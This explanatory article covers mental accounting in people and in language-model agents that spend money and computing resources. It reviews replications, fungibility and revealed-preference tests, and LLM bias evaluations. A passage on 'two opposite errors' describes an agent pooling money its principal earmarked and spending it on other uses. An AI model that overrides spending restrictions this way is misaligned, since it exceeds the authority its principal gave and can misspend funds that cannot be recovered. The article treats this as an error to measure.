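# Mental Accounting in Language Model Agents That Manage Budgets and Resources

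## Mental accounting and what an agent has to spend

Mental accounting means sorting money or other resources into separate accounts, by label, source or purpose, and deciding how to use each one separately instead of considering the total. A household that has used up its restaurant money for the month may turn down a $30 dinner even though it has $400 set aside for holidays in the same bank account. The economist Richard Thaler set out the theory in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985) and reviewed more than a decade of research in *Mental Accounting Matters* (1999). He received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2017, partly for this work.

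That research was about people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer economic questions, and companies use them to build agents that spend computing resources, service credits and other people's money. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the same habit. But they can also add up a total instantly, which ought to make the habit unnecessary. Researchers therefore have to measure whether models treat equal sums unequally.

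Fungibility is the principle that one unit of a resource can replace any other, so only the total should matter to a choice. Suppose a shopper has *a* dollars in a pot labeled "travel" and *b* dollars in a pot labeled "food", and may spend either on anything. If the shopper treats money as fungible, the purchases depend only on *a* + *b*, and moving $10 between the pots has no effect. Mental accounting predicts that the move will affect the purchases. In *Mental Accounting of Time*, Miccoli, Miller and Reips (2026) state the principle for any resources of equal objective value and apply it to time, asking how likely people are to attend an event after its date changes. This general form matters for agents because many of the resources they use are not money.

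In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman separate Thaler's theory into several parts. One is how people perceive an outcome, including whether they see it as a gain or a loss and relative to what. Another is how people assign expenses to accounts. They first have to notice an expense and then post it to an account, much as a bookkeeper does. The theory also covers how often people balance an account (daily, monthly, yearly) and how broadly they define it.

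### Tickets, calculators and category budgets

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of mental accounting in 1981. They asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theater to buy a $10 ticket and finding that they had lost a $10 bill. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and had lost that instead. In both scenarios they were $10 poorer and a ticket would cost $10, but 88% of the first group said they would buy one, compared with only 46% of the second.

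Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, as Miccoli and Reips (2025), in *Exact Versus Conceptual Replication*, summarize it, is that people organize their accounts by topic. The lost ticket already stands in the account for the play, so a second one raises the cost of the evening to $20. The lost bill stands in no account connected with the theater. (The price of the lost ticket is also a sunk cost, a past expense that nobody can recover.)

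In the jacket-and-calculator problem, also from 1981, a shopper is about to buy both items and learns that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $5 less. Tversky and Kahneman told one group that the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, and swapped the prices for the other group. When the calculator cost $15, 68% would make the drive, compared with 29% when it cost $125. The total bill was $140 and the drive saved $5 in both versions, so people seem to have compared the $5 with the price of the calculator.

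Chip Heath and Jack Soll (1996) tested whether spending in one category makes people cut back on later purchases in that category. Someone who paid for a sports ticket on Monday may skip the theater on Friday because she limits her entertainment spending, but also because she has less money or has had enough entertainment for one week. To separate these explanations, Heath and Soll compared the paid ticket with two other scenarios. A flu inoculation at the same price reduces her money by the same amount but doesn't count as entertainment, while a free sports ticket gives her the same entertainment at no cost. If she skips the theater after paying for the sports ticket, but not in the other two cases, the most likely remaining explanation is that she keeps a mental account for entertainment. Heath and Soll found more cutting back after a $50 expense than after a $20 one. The share of people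 who cut back also rose with how typical a purchase was of its category, with correlations of 0.80 for the larger expense and 0.67 for the smaller.

### The value function

Thaler built his theory on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In the standard economic model a person values final wealth. In prospect theory a person values *x*, the change from some reference point, by a function that bends differently on its two sides:

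v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x < 0

The exponents α and β are below 1, so each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The factor λ is above 1, so losses weigh more than equal gains. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25, which makes losing $10 a little more than twice as bad as winning $10 is good.

The jacket problem shows how the value curve applies when a shopper evaluates part of a purchase separately. If the shopper considers the calculator alone and codes its price as a loss, a drop from $15 to $10 is worth 2.25 × (15^0.88 − 10^0.88), or about 7.3 units of value. A drop from $125 to $120 is worth about 5.6. A shopper who considers the entire bill, falling from $140 to $135, gets about 5.5 units whichever item is on sale, and so should answer both versions alike. The formula predicts the right direction,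 although a difference of a third looks modest next to the gap between 68% and 29%. It also does not specify what belongs in *x*. Mental accounting adds to prospect theory's curve a claim about which gains and losses people evaluate together.

### How the human results have held up

Several of the original studies were small, and some did not report a sample size. Li and Feldman reran 17 of the problems from Thaler's review with 1,007 Americans recruited online. About 500 of them answered each problem. Li and Feldman fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews a study's plan before data collection, accepted the finished work in May 2025. Chambers (2025) counts 11 problems with support, 3 with mixed support and 3 with none in the acceptance notice, *Mental accounting under the microscope*.

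The ticket problem replicated, but with a much smaller effect. After losing the bill, 90% of participants would buy a ticket, compared with 77% after losing the ticket, a gap of 13 points where Tversky and Kahneman found 42. Miccoli and Reips found a similar gap at the original $10 price, with 80% against 65% among 410 people. They suspected that inflation had weakened the effect, since a dollar in 1984 was worth about $2.62 in mid-2021 money, and raised both the ticket price and the cash loss to €40. Among 270 people who answered both versions, 69% would buy after losing cash and 36% after losing the ticket. Many answered the two versions differently even though they could see that the losses were equal. A further experiment at €40, in which each of 365 people saw only one version, also found a larger effect than at $10.

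The jacket problem did not replicate. Only 11% would make the drive for the $15 calculator and 7% for the $125 one, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.066). So few people were willing to drive that there was little room for a difference to appear. Barnabas Szaszi, whose review accompanies Chambers's notice, pointed out that 20 minutes of driving now costs at least $5, and would not have classed the result as a failed replication. That seems fair. The result is weak evidence against the effect and a good reason to check 1981 prices before reusing them.

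Category budgets did less well than Li and Feldman's label, "partially successful", might suggest. Each participant saw earlier events costing either $20 or $50 and, for each one, said whether they would buy a $25 theater ticket later that week.

| Earlier event | Would buy, $20 event | Would buy, $50 event |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a dinner | 55% | 40% |
| Received the dinner free | 85% | 83% |
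| Paid for a sports ticket | 41% | 28% |
| Received the sports ticket free | 80% | 78% |
| Paid for a flu inoculation | 43% | 30% |

Paying made a large difference, and the rows for free events show that participants had not simply had enough of going out. But the inoculation put people off the theater as much as the sports ticket did, and more than the dinner did, which an entertainment account cannot explain. The answers look more like those of people who keep one account for all the week's spending. Even that account is narrow, since a $30 difference is a tiny part of most people's yearly income but changed the share of buyers by 13 points in the inoculation rows.

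The replication also found that most people still preferred a sure gain of $100 to an even chance of $200 (84%, against 72% originally) and still gambled when the same amounts were losses (56%, against 64%), as the value function predicts. Thaler's "house money" effect, by which people take more risk with money they have just won, did not replicate as well. After a $30 win, 70% of Thaler's business students accepted a coin flip for $9, compared with 28% of participants in the replication. After a $30 loss, 40% accepted it in the original and 17% in the replication. Thaler's students played for real money, while the replication's online participants only imagined it.

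A larger project, *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries* (Priolo, Stablum and colleagues, 2026), tested 5,589 people, and its results were consistent with the successful replications. Every scenario replicated in the pooled data, and 133 of 147 effects replicated when analyzed separately, though effects from higher-income countries tended to be weaker in lower-income ones. So mental accounting in people is real and widespread, but the size of the effect depends heavily on prices, wording and who is answering. Comparisons between a language model and "the human result" on the ticket problem therefore need to specify whether they use the 42-point or the 13-point result.

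### What an agent can spend

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools. At each step, the model writes a request, such as to search the web, run code or pay a bill. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next request. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or something stops it. The agent's principal is the person or organization whose resources it uses up.

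An agent's resources come in several units. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of one. API credits are a prepaid balance for using a model or another service through an application programming interface, which lets one program call another.

| Resource | What uses it up | What it exchanges for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All text the model reads or writes | Money buys them at a posted price; a buyer can seldom sell them back |
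| Tool calls | Each search, code run or outside request | Some cost only the tokens in their results; others carry a fee per call |
| Time | Waiting for the model and its tools | It has no posted price; running several copies at once buys time with tokens |
| API credits | Any use that the provider charges to the balance | Money buys them, usually at face value; other providers do not accept them |
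| Money | Purchases through a card, wallet or connected account | Anything on sale that the principal permits, including tokens and credits |

Exchange rates between these units can shift in the middle of a task. Model providers commonly charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads, and in the simplest design the agent rereads its whole record at every step. Suppose reading costs $2 per million tokens and writing costs $10, and an agent's record grows by 2,000 tokens a step, 500 of which the agent writes. Over 50 steps it reads 2.55 million tokens, for $5.10, and writes 25,000, for 25 cents. Reading costs less than a cent at the first step and 20 cents at the fiftieth. Over 100 steps, reading costs about $20, four times as much for twice as many steps. Providers often discount text they have recently processed, which lowers the total, but later steps still cost more than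 earlier ones. An agent that counts every tool call as costing the same will therefore misjudge its spending, whether or not labels also affect how it budgets.

Exchange is also mostly one-way, since money can be converted into credits and credits into tokens, but often not back. An agent with $20 in search credits and $20 in a wallet therefore has only $20 for a train ticket. Treating balances separately is not a mistake when they can't be exchanged. But if an agent has two $20 balances on the same card, labeled "travel" and "supplies" with no rule attached to either label, it has $40 to spend on the ticket.

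Consumer products have begun to give agents access to such balances. OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that work across a user's apps, and they have been open to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since December 2, 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only through the Dots of US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. For now, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

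OpenAI expects that users will later delegate purchases entirely, within limits such as "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", as quoted by Steele. Those settings would be labeled pots, close to the category budgets that Heath and Soll studied, except that the principal sets them and the agent spends from them. The source of money will matter as well as its purpose. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. For a person, the refund is a windfall, which Thaler's theory predicts people will treat differently from salary. An agent that later shops for the same user may see the $300 as an entry marked "refund" or only as part of a higher balance. If nothing else has changed, fungibility requires the same purchases in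 both cases.

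## When separate pots are an error and how to test for it

To test whether an agent treats money as fungible, a researcher can move some money from one pot to another and keep the rest of the task the same. The agent's purchases should not change, provided that transfers between pots are free and allowed and that the labels carry no information about what the agent's principal wants. Because models' outputs are usually partly random, the researcher has to run the task many times with each split and compare how often the agent makes each purchase.

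### A worked allocation

Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between two uses, and that spending x on the first and y on the second is worth this much to its principal:

V(x, y) = 10√x + 20√y

Because of the square roots, each further dollar adds less than the one before. One more dollar adds about 5/√x in the first use and 10/√y in the second. If these amounts differ, the agent can gain by moving money to the use where a dollar adds more, so they are equal at the best allocation, which requires y = 4x. The agent should spend $20 on the first use and $80 on the second, for a value of 223.6.

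Suppose the same $100 instead arrives as $60 labeled for the first use and $40 labeled for the second, and the agent treats the labels as binding. The value falls to 203.95, a loss of about 9%. An agent free to allocate the money could reach 203.95 with only $83.19, so keeping to the pots wastes almost $17.

The shadow price of a limited resource is the extra value one more unit would bring. With fixed pots, another dollar is worth 0.65 in the first pot and 1.58 in the second. Under free allocation, it is worth 1.12 in both. Unequal shadow prices mean that a transfer would help, and here moving one dollar from the first pot to the second gains about 0.92.

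The loss depends on how closely the pots match the best division of the money. The agent loses nothing with pots of $20 and $80, and only 0.2% of the value with pots of $25 and $75. With the $20 and $80 pots, an agent that ignores the labels makes the same purchases as one that obeys them, so a test that uses only that split cannot distinguish the two. With pots of $30 and $70, the first agent still spends $20 and $80, while the second spends what each pot holds. A good test therefore uses several splits and measures the size of the loss separately from how often the error occurs.

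### Testing from purchases and prices

A researcher who cannot move the money may still have a record of what an agent bought and at what prices. Economists use such records to infer what buyers prefer from the affordable alternatives they turned down, a method called revealed preference.

Suppose an agent buys database searches and market reports. On Monday a search costs $1 and a report $2, and the agent buys 20 searches and 40 reports for $100. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 40 searches and 20 reports, again for $100. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $80 on Monday, so the agent seems to prefer Monday's. But Monday's bundle would have cost only $80 on Tuesday, which suggests the opposite preference. If more searches and reports are always better, no single ranking of the bundles fits both choices.

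The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such reversals, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that buyers who satisfy it behave as if they were maximizing something. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains in proposing such tests for language models, a record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, increasing in every good and with no increasing returns, makes every recorded choice the best one affordable. An equivalent condition is that one can find a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

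Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ)

Here q lists the quantities in a bundle, p lists the prices, U is the bundle's value, and λ is the shadow price of the budget on that occasion. The last term is the extra amount that bundle s would have cost at the prices of occasion t, converted into value. Bundle s can be better than bundle t by at most that much, or the buyer should have chosen s on occasion t. For Monday and Tuesday the extra cost is −$20 in both directions, so each bundle would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible.

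The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. It is the fraction, at most 1, to which every budget in the comparisons must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The CCEI for the searches and reports is 0.8, because the contradiction lasts until the budgets fall below $80.

Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, extend Afriat's inequalities to buyers who keep accounts. In their model of pure mental accounting, each good belongs permanently to one of M accounts. The balances may change from one period to the next, and the buyer makes the best choice that overdraws no account. The researcher sees neither the accounts nor the balances. Each account m now has its own shadow price:

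Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + Σₘ λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ)

The puzzling purchases make sense if searches and reports had separate accounts. The agent had $20 for searches on Monday and $80 on Tuesday, with the rest for reports, and it spent each account in full. If an extra dollar in the smaller account was worth twice as much as one in the larger account, the two bundles can be equally good and both inequalities hold.

That explanation is too easy to reach, however. Blow and Crawford prove that any record passes when there are as many accounts as goods. With a single account, the condition is GARP. The theory is therefore informative only between these extremes, where one fixed grouping of goods has to account for every violation. Finding that grouping can take a lot of computing, because 10 goods can be grouped in 115,975 ways and 12 goods in 4,213,597. In an experiment on an agent, the researcher has usually chosen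 the labels and can start from those groups.

Their second model, separable accounts, adds the assumption that trade-offs within an account do not depend on what the buyer has in the others, so a researcher only has to check GARP inside each account. This is a strong assumption, since a traveler's choice between a hotel near the airport and one downtown may well depend on the flight, even if flights and hotels have separate accounts.

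In the third model, labeled income, part of the budget carries a label that the buyer is free to ignore. Blow and Crawford's examples are Child Benefit and the Winter Fuel Payment in the UK, both paid in cash. The buyer feels bound to spend at least the labeled amount on the matching goods, group A, and a number μ measures the force of the label:

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) − μₜ pₜᴬ·(qₛᴬ − qₜᴬ)

Blow and Crawford print the last term with a plus sign, but a minimum on spending implies a minus sign, because the minimum moves money to a use where it is worth less. In the worked allocation, suppose $40 of the $100 is labeled for the first use. The agent spends $40 on the first use, where another dollar is worth 0.79, and $60 on the second, where another dollar is worth 1.29. The difference, 0.50, is μ. If only $10 is labeled for the first use, μ is zero, since the agent would spend $20 there anyway.

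US food benefits provide evidence on that last prediction. Households can spend benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) only on food. A household that already spends more than its benefit on food can use the benefit for groceries and keep the cash it saves, so the benefit is worth the same as cash. Using retail records, Hastings and Shapiro (2018) found in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* that each dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, far more than a dollar of cash did, even in those households. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How do American families spend food benefits?*, a $200 benefit adds a little over $100 to the monthly grocery bill, while $200 in cash might add $20. The result contradicts both fungibility and the labeled-income model, in which the label has no effect once a household spends more than the labeled amount.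 Pure accounting, in which the benefit adds to a separate food account, fits better. Abeler and Marklein (2017), in *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption*, ran a laboratory experiment with real incentives and also found that people changed what they consumed to match a label on part of their budget.

A buyer can keep category budgets and still be fully rational if the buyer also sets them well. Blow and Crawford give two rational benchmarks. In both, the buyer first divides the total among categories and then shops within each. In the first, the buyer adds up separate values for the categories. Its inequalities are like those for separable accounts, except that all the categories share a single shadow price λₜ. Money is therefore fungible across categories, as in the worked allocation, where free choice gave 1.12 in both uses. The second benchmark treats each category as a single good with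 its own price index and requires spending across categories to satisfy GARP. It also implies that doubling a category's budget doubles every purchase within it.

A perfect GARP score does not rule out mental accounting. Some rational buyers want to spend a fixed share of their income on each category, whatever the prices. Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026) point out in *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* that these buyers' purchases are indistinguishable from those of someone with rigid budgets. An agent that always spends $50 on searches and $50 on reports would therefore have a CCEI of 1. To find out whether it is following labels, a researcher has to move money between the pots.

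### Revealed-preference tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such tests, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times and calculated one CCEI score per run. They also gave the tasks to 347 people.

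Two variations changed only how the choice was presented. One gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The other had the model pick from a list of 11 possible allocations.

| Average CCEI | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
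| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format the model was more consistent than people, and 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random failed the test. Rewording the prices removed the model's advantage, although the available choices were the same. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when a format was unfamiliar. Splitting every budget evenly would earn a perfect score, so this habit could have lowered the scores only if the model followed it in some tasks and not others.

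*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Putting all 25 tasks in one prompt made the small models less consistent but did not affect the large ones. Multiple-choice answers also lowered the small models' scores.

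Assigning the models an age, sex or occupation made no difference to consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced consistency. Results in this literature depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes. Andrews adds that Chen and colleagues' tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer tests would be easy to run because models can answer many questions cheaply.

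*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examines in more detail how presentation affects choice. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had them answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, they calculated the exact probability of each answer from the scores the model assigned to the letters. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

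The models handled the economic content well. All 12 always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk. When a model ranked investment A above B and B above C, it also ranked A above C in at least 95% of cases. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%.

The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. In one test, Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment as both option A and option B. A model that chose each letter with equal probability would score 1, and one that always chose the same letter would score 0. Scores ranged from 0.000, for three models including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B. In another test, they added a third option that was worse than both others, which should not affect the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. Gemma 4 averaged 0.122 and Llama 3.1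 8B averaged 0.920, with the rest in between.

A preference for one letter does no harm when the options are identical, but it can decide a close choice, and a test of fungibility consists of close choices. If the travel pot is listed first, as option A, a model that favors A will appear to prefer travel money. In their other tests, Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders and removing the part of the preference that stayed with the letter. Tests with labeled pots need the same correction.

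All 12 models were averse to risk, but their degree of aversion varied by a factor of nearly four, so two agents with the same vague instruction could invest the same money differently. Buchanan and Foster also changed the risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B by training it toward a value of 0.0045, and measured 0.00456 on new choices. The training raised the model's score for treating identical options alike to 0.987, but lowered its score on the irrelevant third option from 0.920 to 0.800.

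None of the models reasoned before answering, and several, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, dated from 2024. An agent that works through a purchase step by step may choose differently. More importantly, none of these experiments divided the money into labeled pots. They show that models can choose consistently from one budget and that wording can affect their choices. This makes sensitivity to labels plausible, but the experiments did not measure it.

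### When separation is right

The test assumes that transfers between pots are free and allowed. That assumption fails when the owner of the money has earmarked a pot, meaning restricted what it can be spent on. If a charity gives an agent $60 for textbooks and $40 for software, and the donors restricted each gift to that use, the agent can't treat the money as a single $100 budget.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires some funds to be kept separate. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US common law, an agent must not mix the principal's property with anyone else's and must keep accounts of it, unless the two have agreed otherwise. An AI agent is not a legal person, so this kind of duty would fall on the people or companies that operate it. For example, a service that shops for two clients with $50 each must not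 treat the money as a single $100 budget. The rule separates money by owner, so whether one client's travel money can pay for supplies depends on that client's instructions.

Balances that an agent cannot exchange also have to stay separate. Software such as *Concordat* (2026), a library for building agents, tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars as separate limits and stops the agent when any of them runs out. When exchange is possible but loses money, as when a provider converts credits at a poor rate, the agent can use the shadow prices to find the lowest rate worth accepting. With pots of $60 and $40 in the worked allocation, moving money from the first to the second is worthwhile only if at least 41 cents of every dollar arrive.

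Separate accounts can also help people control their own spending. Someone who expects to overspend on restaurants may do better with a fixed limit, even if the limit is sometimes too low. Blow and Crawford cite work by Simone Galperti (2019) showing that capping spending on particular goods can be optimal for people who give too much weight to the present. Accounts also save attention, since a person with a food budget doesn't have to compare every meal with every other use of the money. Saving attention matters less for an agent, which can compare totals with little computation. Self-control may still be a reason for separate accounts, because the agent's principal may have set the limit to curb habits that the agent would otherwise indulge.

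Burgh and colleagues offer a reason for fixed budgets that applies even to a perfectly patient buyer. Suppose a seller with no competitors and negligible costs charges $5 a unit. One buyer always wants 10 units, up to some maximum price, and another always spends $50. Both buy 10 units at $5. If the seller raises the price to $8, the first buyer pays $80, while the second still pays $50 and gets 6.25 units, so the seller gains nothing by charging the second buyer more. A buyer who revises the budget whenever prices change keeps this protection only if the budget categories are substitutes. If they are complements, like flights and hotels, the buyer responds to a higher price by moving money toward the seller.

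The drawback of a rigid budget is that, as in the worked example, it can leave money idle in one category while another goes short. Burgh and colleagues also find that the benefit disappears as competition increases. The benefit also depends on the seller knowing, or learning from the buyer's behavior, that the budget is fixed, because otherwise the budget gives the seller no reason to hold prices down.

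Sociologists have a different objection to calling separate accounts a mistake. The marketing researchers Soman and Ahn describe an economist who could pay for a home renovation by borrowing at a high interest rate or by using his three-year-old son's education savings, which earned little. Using the savings would have been cheaper, but he couldn't bring himself to touch them. Nina Bandelj, Fred Wherry and Viviana Zelizer (quoted in Andrew Gelman's *Why they aren’t behavioral economists*) argue that parents who manage such a fund are also managing their relationships. A mother who gambled away the college fund would damage her relationship with her child, and probably with her spouse.

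This explains why a parent might reasonably pay something to keep the fund intact, but it doesn't show that doing so always serves the child. One reader of Gelman's post replied that if the account is legally the parent's, refusing to use it can leave less money when the child needs it. If borrowing costs 8% and the savings earn 2%, borrowing $10,000 instead of using the fund costs the family $600 a year, which the parent could have added to the fund. The better choice depends on what the fund means to the family. An agent given only a balance and a label cannot work that out, so it should ask before using the money for something else.

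### Two opposite errors

An agent can treat pooled money as walled off, or it can spend earmarked money on something else. The worked allocation shows that the same behavior can be right or wrong, depending on what the principal allows:

| $60 and $40 in two pots | Agent keeps to the pots | Agent pools the money |
|---|---|---|
| Principal allows transfers | Error: value 203.95 | Correct: value 223.6 |
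| Principal has earmarked both pots | Correct: value 203.95 | Error: value 223.6 |

Pooling earmarked money is an error even though it produces more value. A benchmark that scores only how much an agent achieves with its budget would therefore count this error as a success, while one that scores only compliance would miss the value lost when an agent keeps funds separate unnecessarily. To detect both errors, a researcher can keep the balances, prices and needs the same and change only the sentence that states whether transfers are allowed.

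A test should report error rates separately for cases where transfers are allowed and cases where they are not. An agent that always pools gets every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong, while an agent that never pools does the reverse. If the test contains equal numbers of both, each agent scores 50% overall, although the first would misspend a restricted grant and the second would leave a client's money idle.

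Instructions in real use are often less clear than those in an experiment. A principal who only labels a pot "travel" may mean a firm limit or a rough plan. Asking which is meant is then a reasonable third response, and a test should record it separately from either error. How long an agent should hesitate before moving money depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Money left in a pot is usually still there the next day, but a principal may not be able to recover a grant that the agent has spent on the wrong thing.

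## Labels and sources: whether models treat equal money unequally

Researchers have mostly tested language models for mental accounting with survey questions. The questions describe a purchase or a loss and ask the model what it would do, then change which account the money belongs to while keeping the amount the same. Such surveys are easier to run than the fungibility test, which moves money between accounts an agent is spending from, but their results are easier to misinterpret because changing the account often changes something else in the story.

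*Do LLMs Keep Mental Accounts?*, by Zhen-Song Chen, Wei-Chen Jiao and colleagues, covers several parts of Thaler's theory. Its subtitle names nonfungibility, sensitivity to sunk costs, and hedonic framing, which is grouping gains and losses so that they feel as good as possible. The economics index IDEAS lists the paper in the September 2026 issue of *Group Decision and Negotiation*. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) report in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that the sunk-cost effects in Chen and Jiao's experiments varied in strength and direction across models and conditions.

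Averaging results across models can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Suppose a past expense makes one model 10 points more likely to continue a project and another 10 points less likely. Their average effect is zero, although both models respond to money they cannot recover. Other work also gives reason not to assume a single effect across language models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under any condition. Leng, in *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?*, found a human-like value curve when the questions were in Spanish or French but not in English or Chinese.

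### A ticket problem for managers

The largest early test was part of *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, in which Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Developers have since replaced all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful to understand.

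Malberg and colleagues chose the biases that management publications discuss most. For each bias, they wrote two templates that differ only in the part meant to produce it. They had GPT-4o fill the gaps in the templates with details from 200 business scenarios, which covered eight management jobs in each of 25 industries. They gave each model 1,000 tests of mental accounting, five per scenario. They also checked 300 tests by hand, 10 for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

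Each model answered the two versions in separate conversations, so it could not compare them. It could reason freely before choosing from a scale, either seven levels of agreement or percentages from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The options appeared in reverse order in a random half of the tests, to offset any preference for the first option listed.

In its most common form, the bias score for a pair of answers a₁ and a₂ is:

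m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

The factor k is 1 or −1 and adjusts the sign to suit the test. A score of 0 means the two answers were the same, and a positive score means they differed in the direction expected of people. A model that answers 7 in one version and 2 in the other scores 0.71. A program that chose at random averaged about zero because its positive and negative scores canceled out. When Malberg and colleagues ignored the sign, its scores averaged 0.54.

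GPT-4o scored 0.74 on mental accounting. Among its 30 scores, only survivorship bias, the habit of judging from successes and overlooking failures, had a higher positive value (0.79). The same formula can be applied to the human results. Tversky and Kahneman's 88% and 46% would produce a score of 0.48, as would the 69% and 36% that Miccoli and Reips found at €40. Li and Feldman's 90% and 77% would produce only 0.14. GPT-4o's score is higher than all three, though the comparison is loose because the human figures are shares of people who would buy a ticket, while the model chose a point on a scale.

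It was not typical of the 20 models, however. The published results rank the biases from highest average to lowest, and mental accounting comes fifteenth. Hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, comes tenth with an average of 0.24, so the average for mental accounting can be no higher than that. This means the other 19 models averaged about 0.2 or less. Across all 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between how biased a model was and its size or general ability.

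Part of the spread may come from the formula. A model that moves from 10% to 0% scores 1, while one that moves from 100% to 90% scores 0.1, although both moved by 10 points. A model that is less willing to spend in general will therefore look more biased than a more willing one with the same sensitivity to accounts. Reporting the average answer to each version alongside the score would show whether a high score reflects sensitivity to accounts or a low overall willingness to spend.

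### A failed investment is not a lost ticket

The more serious problem is that the test, which is modeled on the ticket problem, replaces the lost ticket with a manager's failed investment. The failure may well be a reason not to make the investment again, whereas losing a ticket gives the buyer no reason to think the play is bad.

Suppose a company can pay $10,000 for an advertising campaign that brings in $25,000 if it succeeds. Half of such campaigns suit the product and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half do not and succeed 20% of the time. Before trying one, the manager expects a 50% chance of success and therefore an average revenue of $12,500, so the campaign is a good buy.

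Now suppose the company runs the campaign and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the campaign suits the product falls from 50% to 20%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

A second attempt then has a 32% chance of succeeding (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) and an expected return of $8,000, so the manager should decline. If a thief had taken $10,000 from the company instead, the chance of success would still be 50% and the manager should go ahead. A manager who treats every dollar alike could therefore answer 100% after the theft and 0% after the failure, and would receive the maximum bias score of 1 for doing so.

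GPT-4o's 0.74 could therefore reflect mental accounting, a sensible response to bad news, or some of each. A better test would separate the loss of money from the evidence about the project, much as Heath and Soll did with their flu inoculation and free ticket:

| What happens before the decision | Money lost | Loss belongs to the project | Reason to doubt the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes $10,000 in cash | $10,000 | No | No |
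| A flood destroys $10,000 of printed advertisements | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| The first campaign fails | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The first campaign fails, and a guarantee repays its cost | None | No lasting loss | Yes |

The theft and the flood are the cases that match the lost bill and the lost ticket. If a model is less willing to pay for the advertisements after the flood than after the theft, mental accounting is the likely reason. The campaign with a guarantee shows how much the bad news matters by itself, provided it is compared with a version in which nothing has happened and the company has the same amount of money.

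GPT-4o scored only 0.12 on another of the 30 biases, escalation of commitment, which means putting more money into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. This bias predicts more willingness to reinvest after a failure, whereas the ticket problem predicts less. The low score fits either reading, because a model would be slow to escalate if it treated failure as bad news or if it charged the second attempt to an account already showing a loss.

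### The jacket problem and uniform answers
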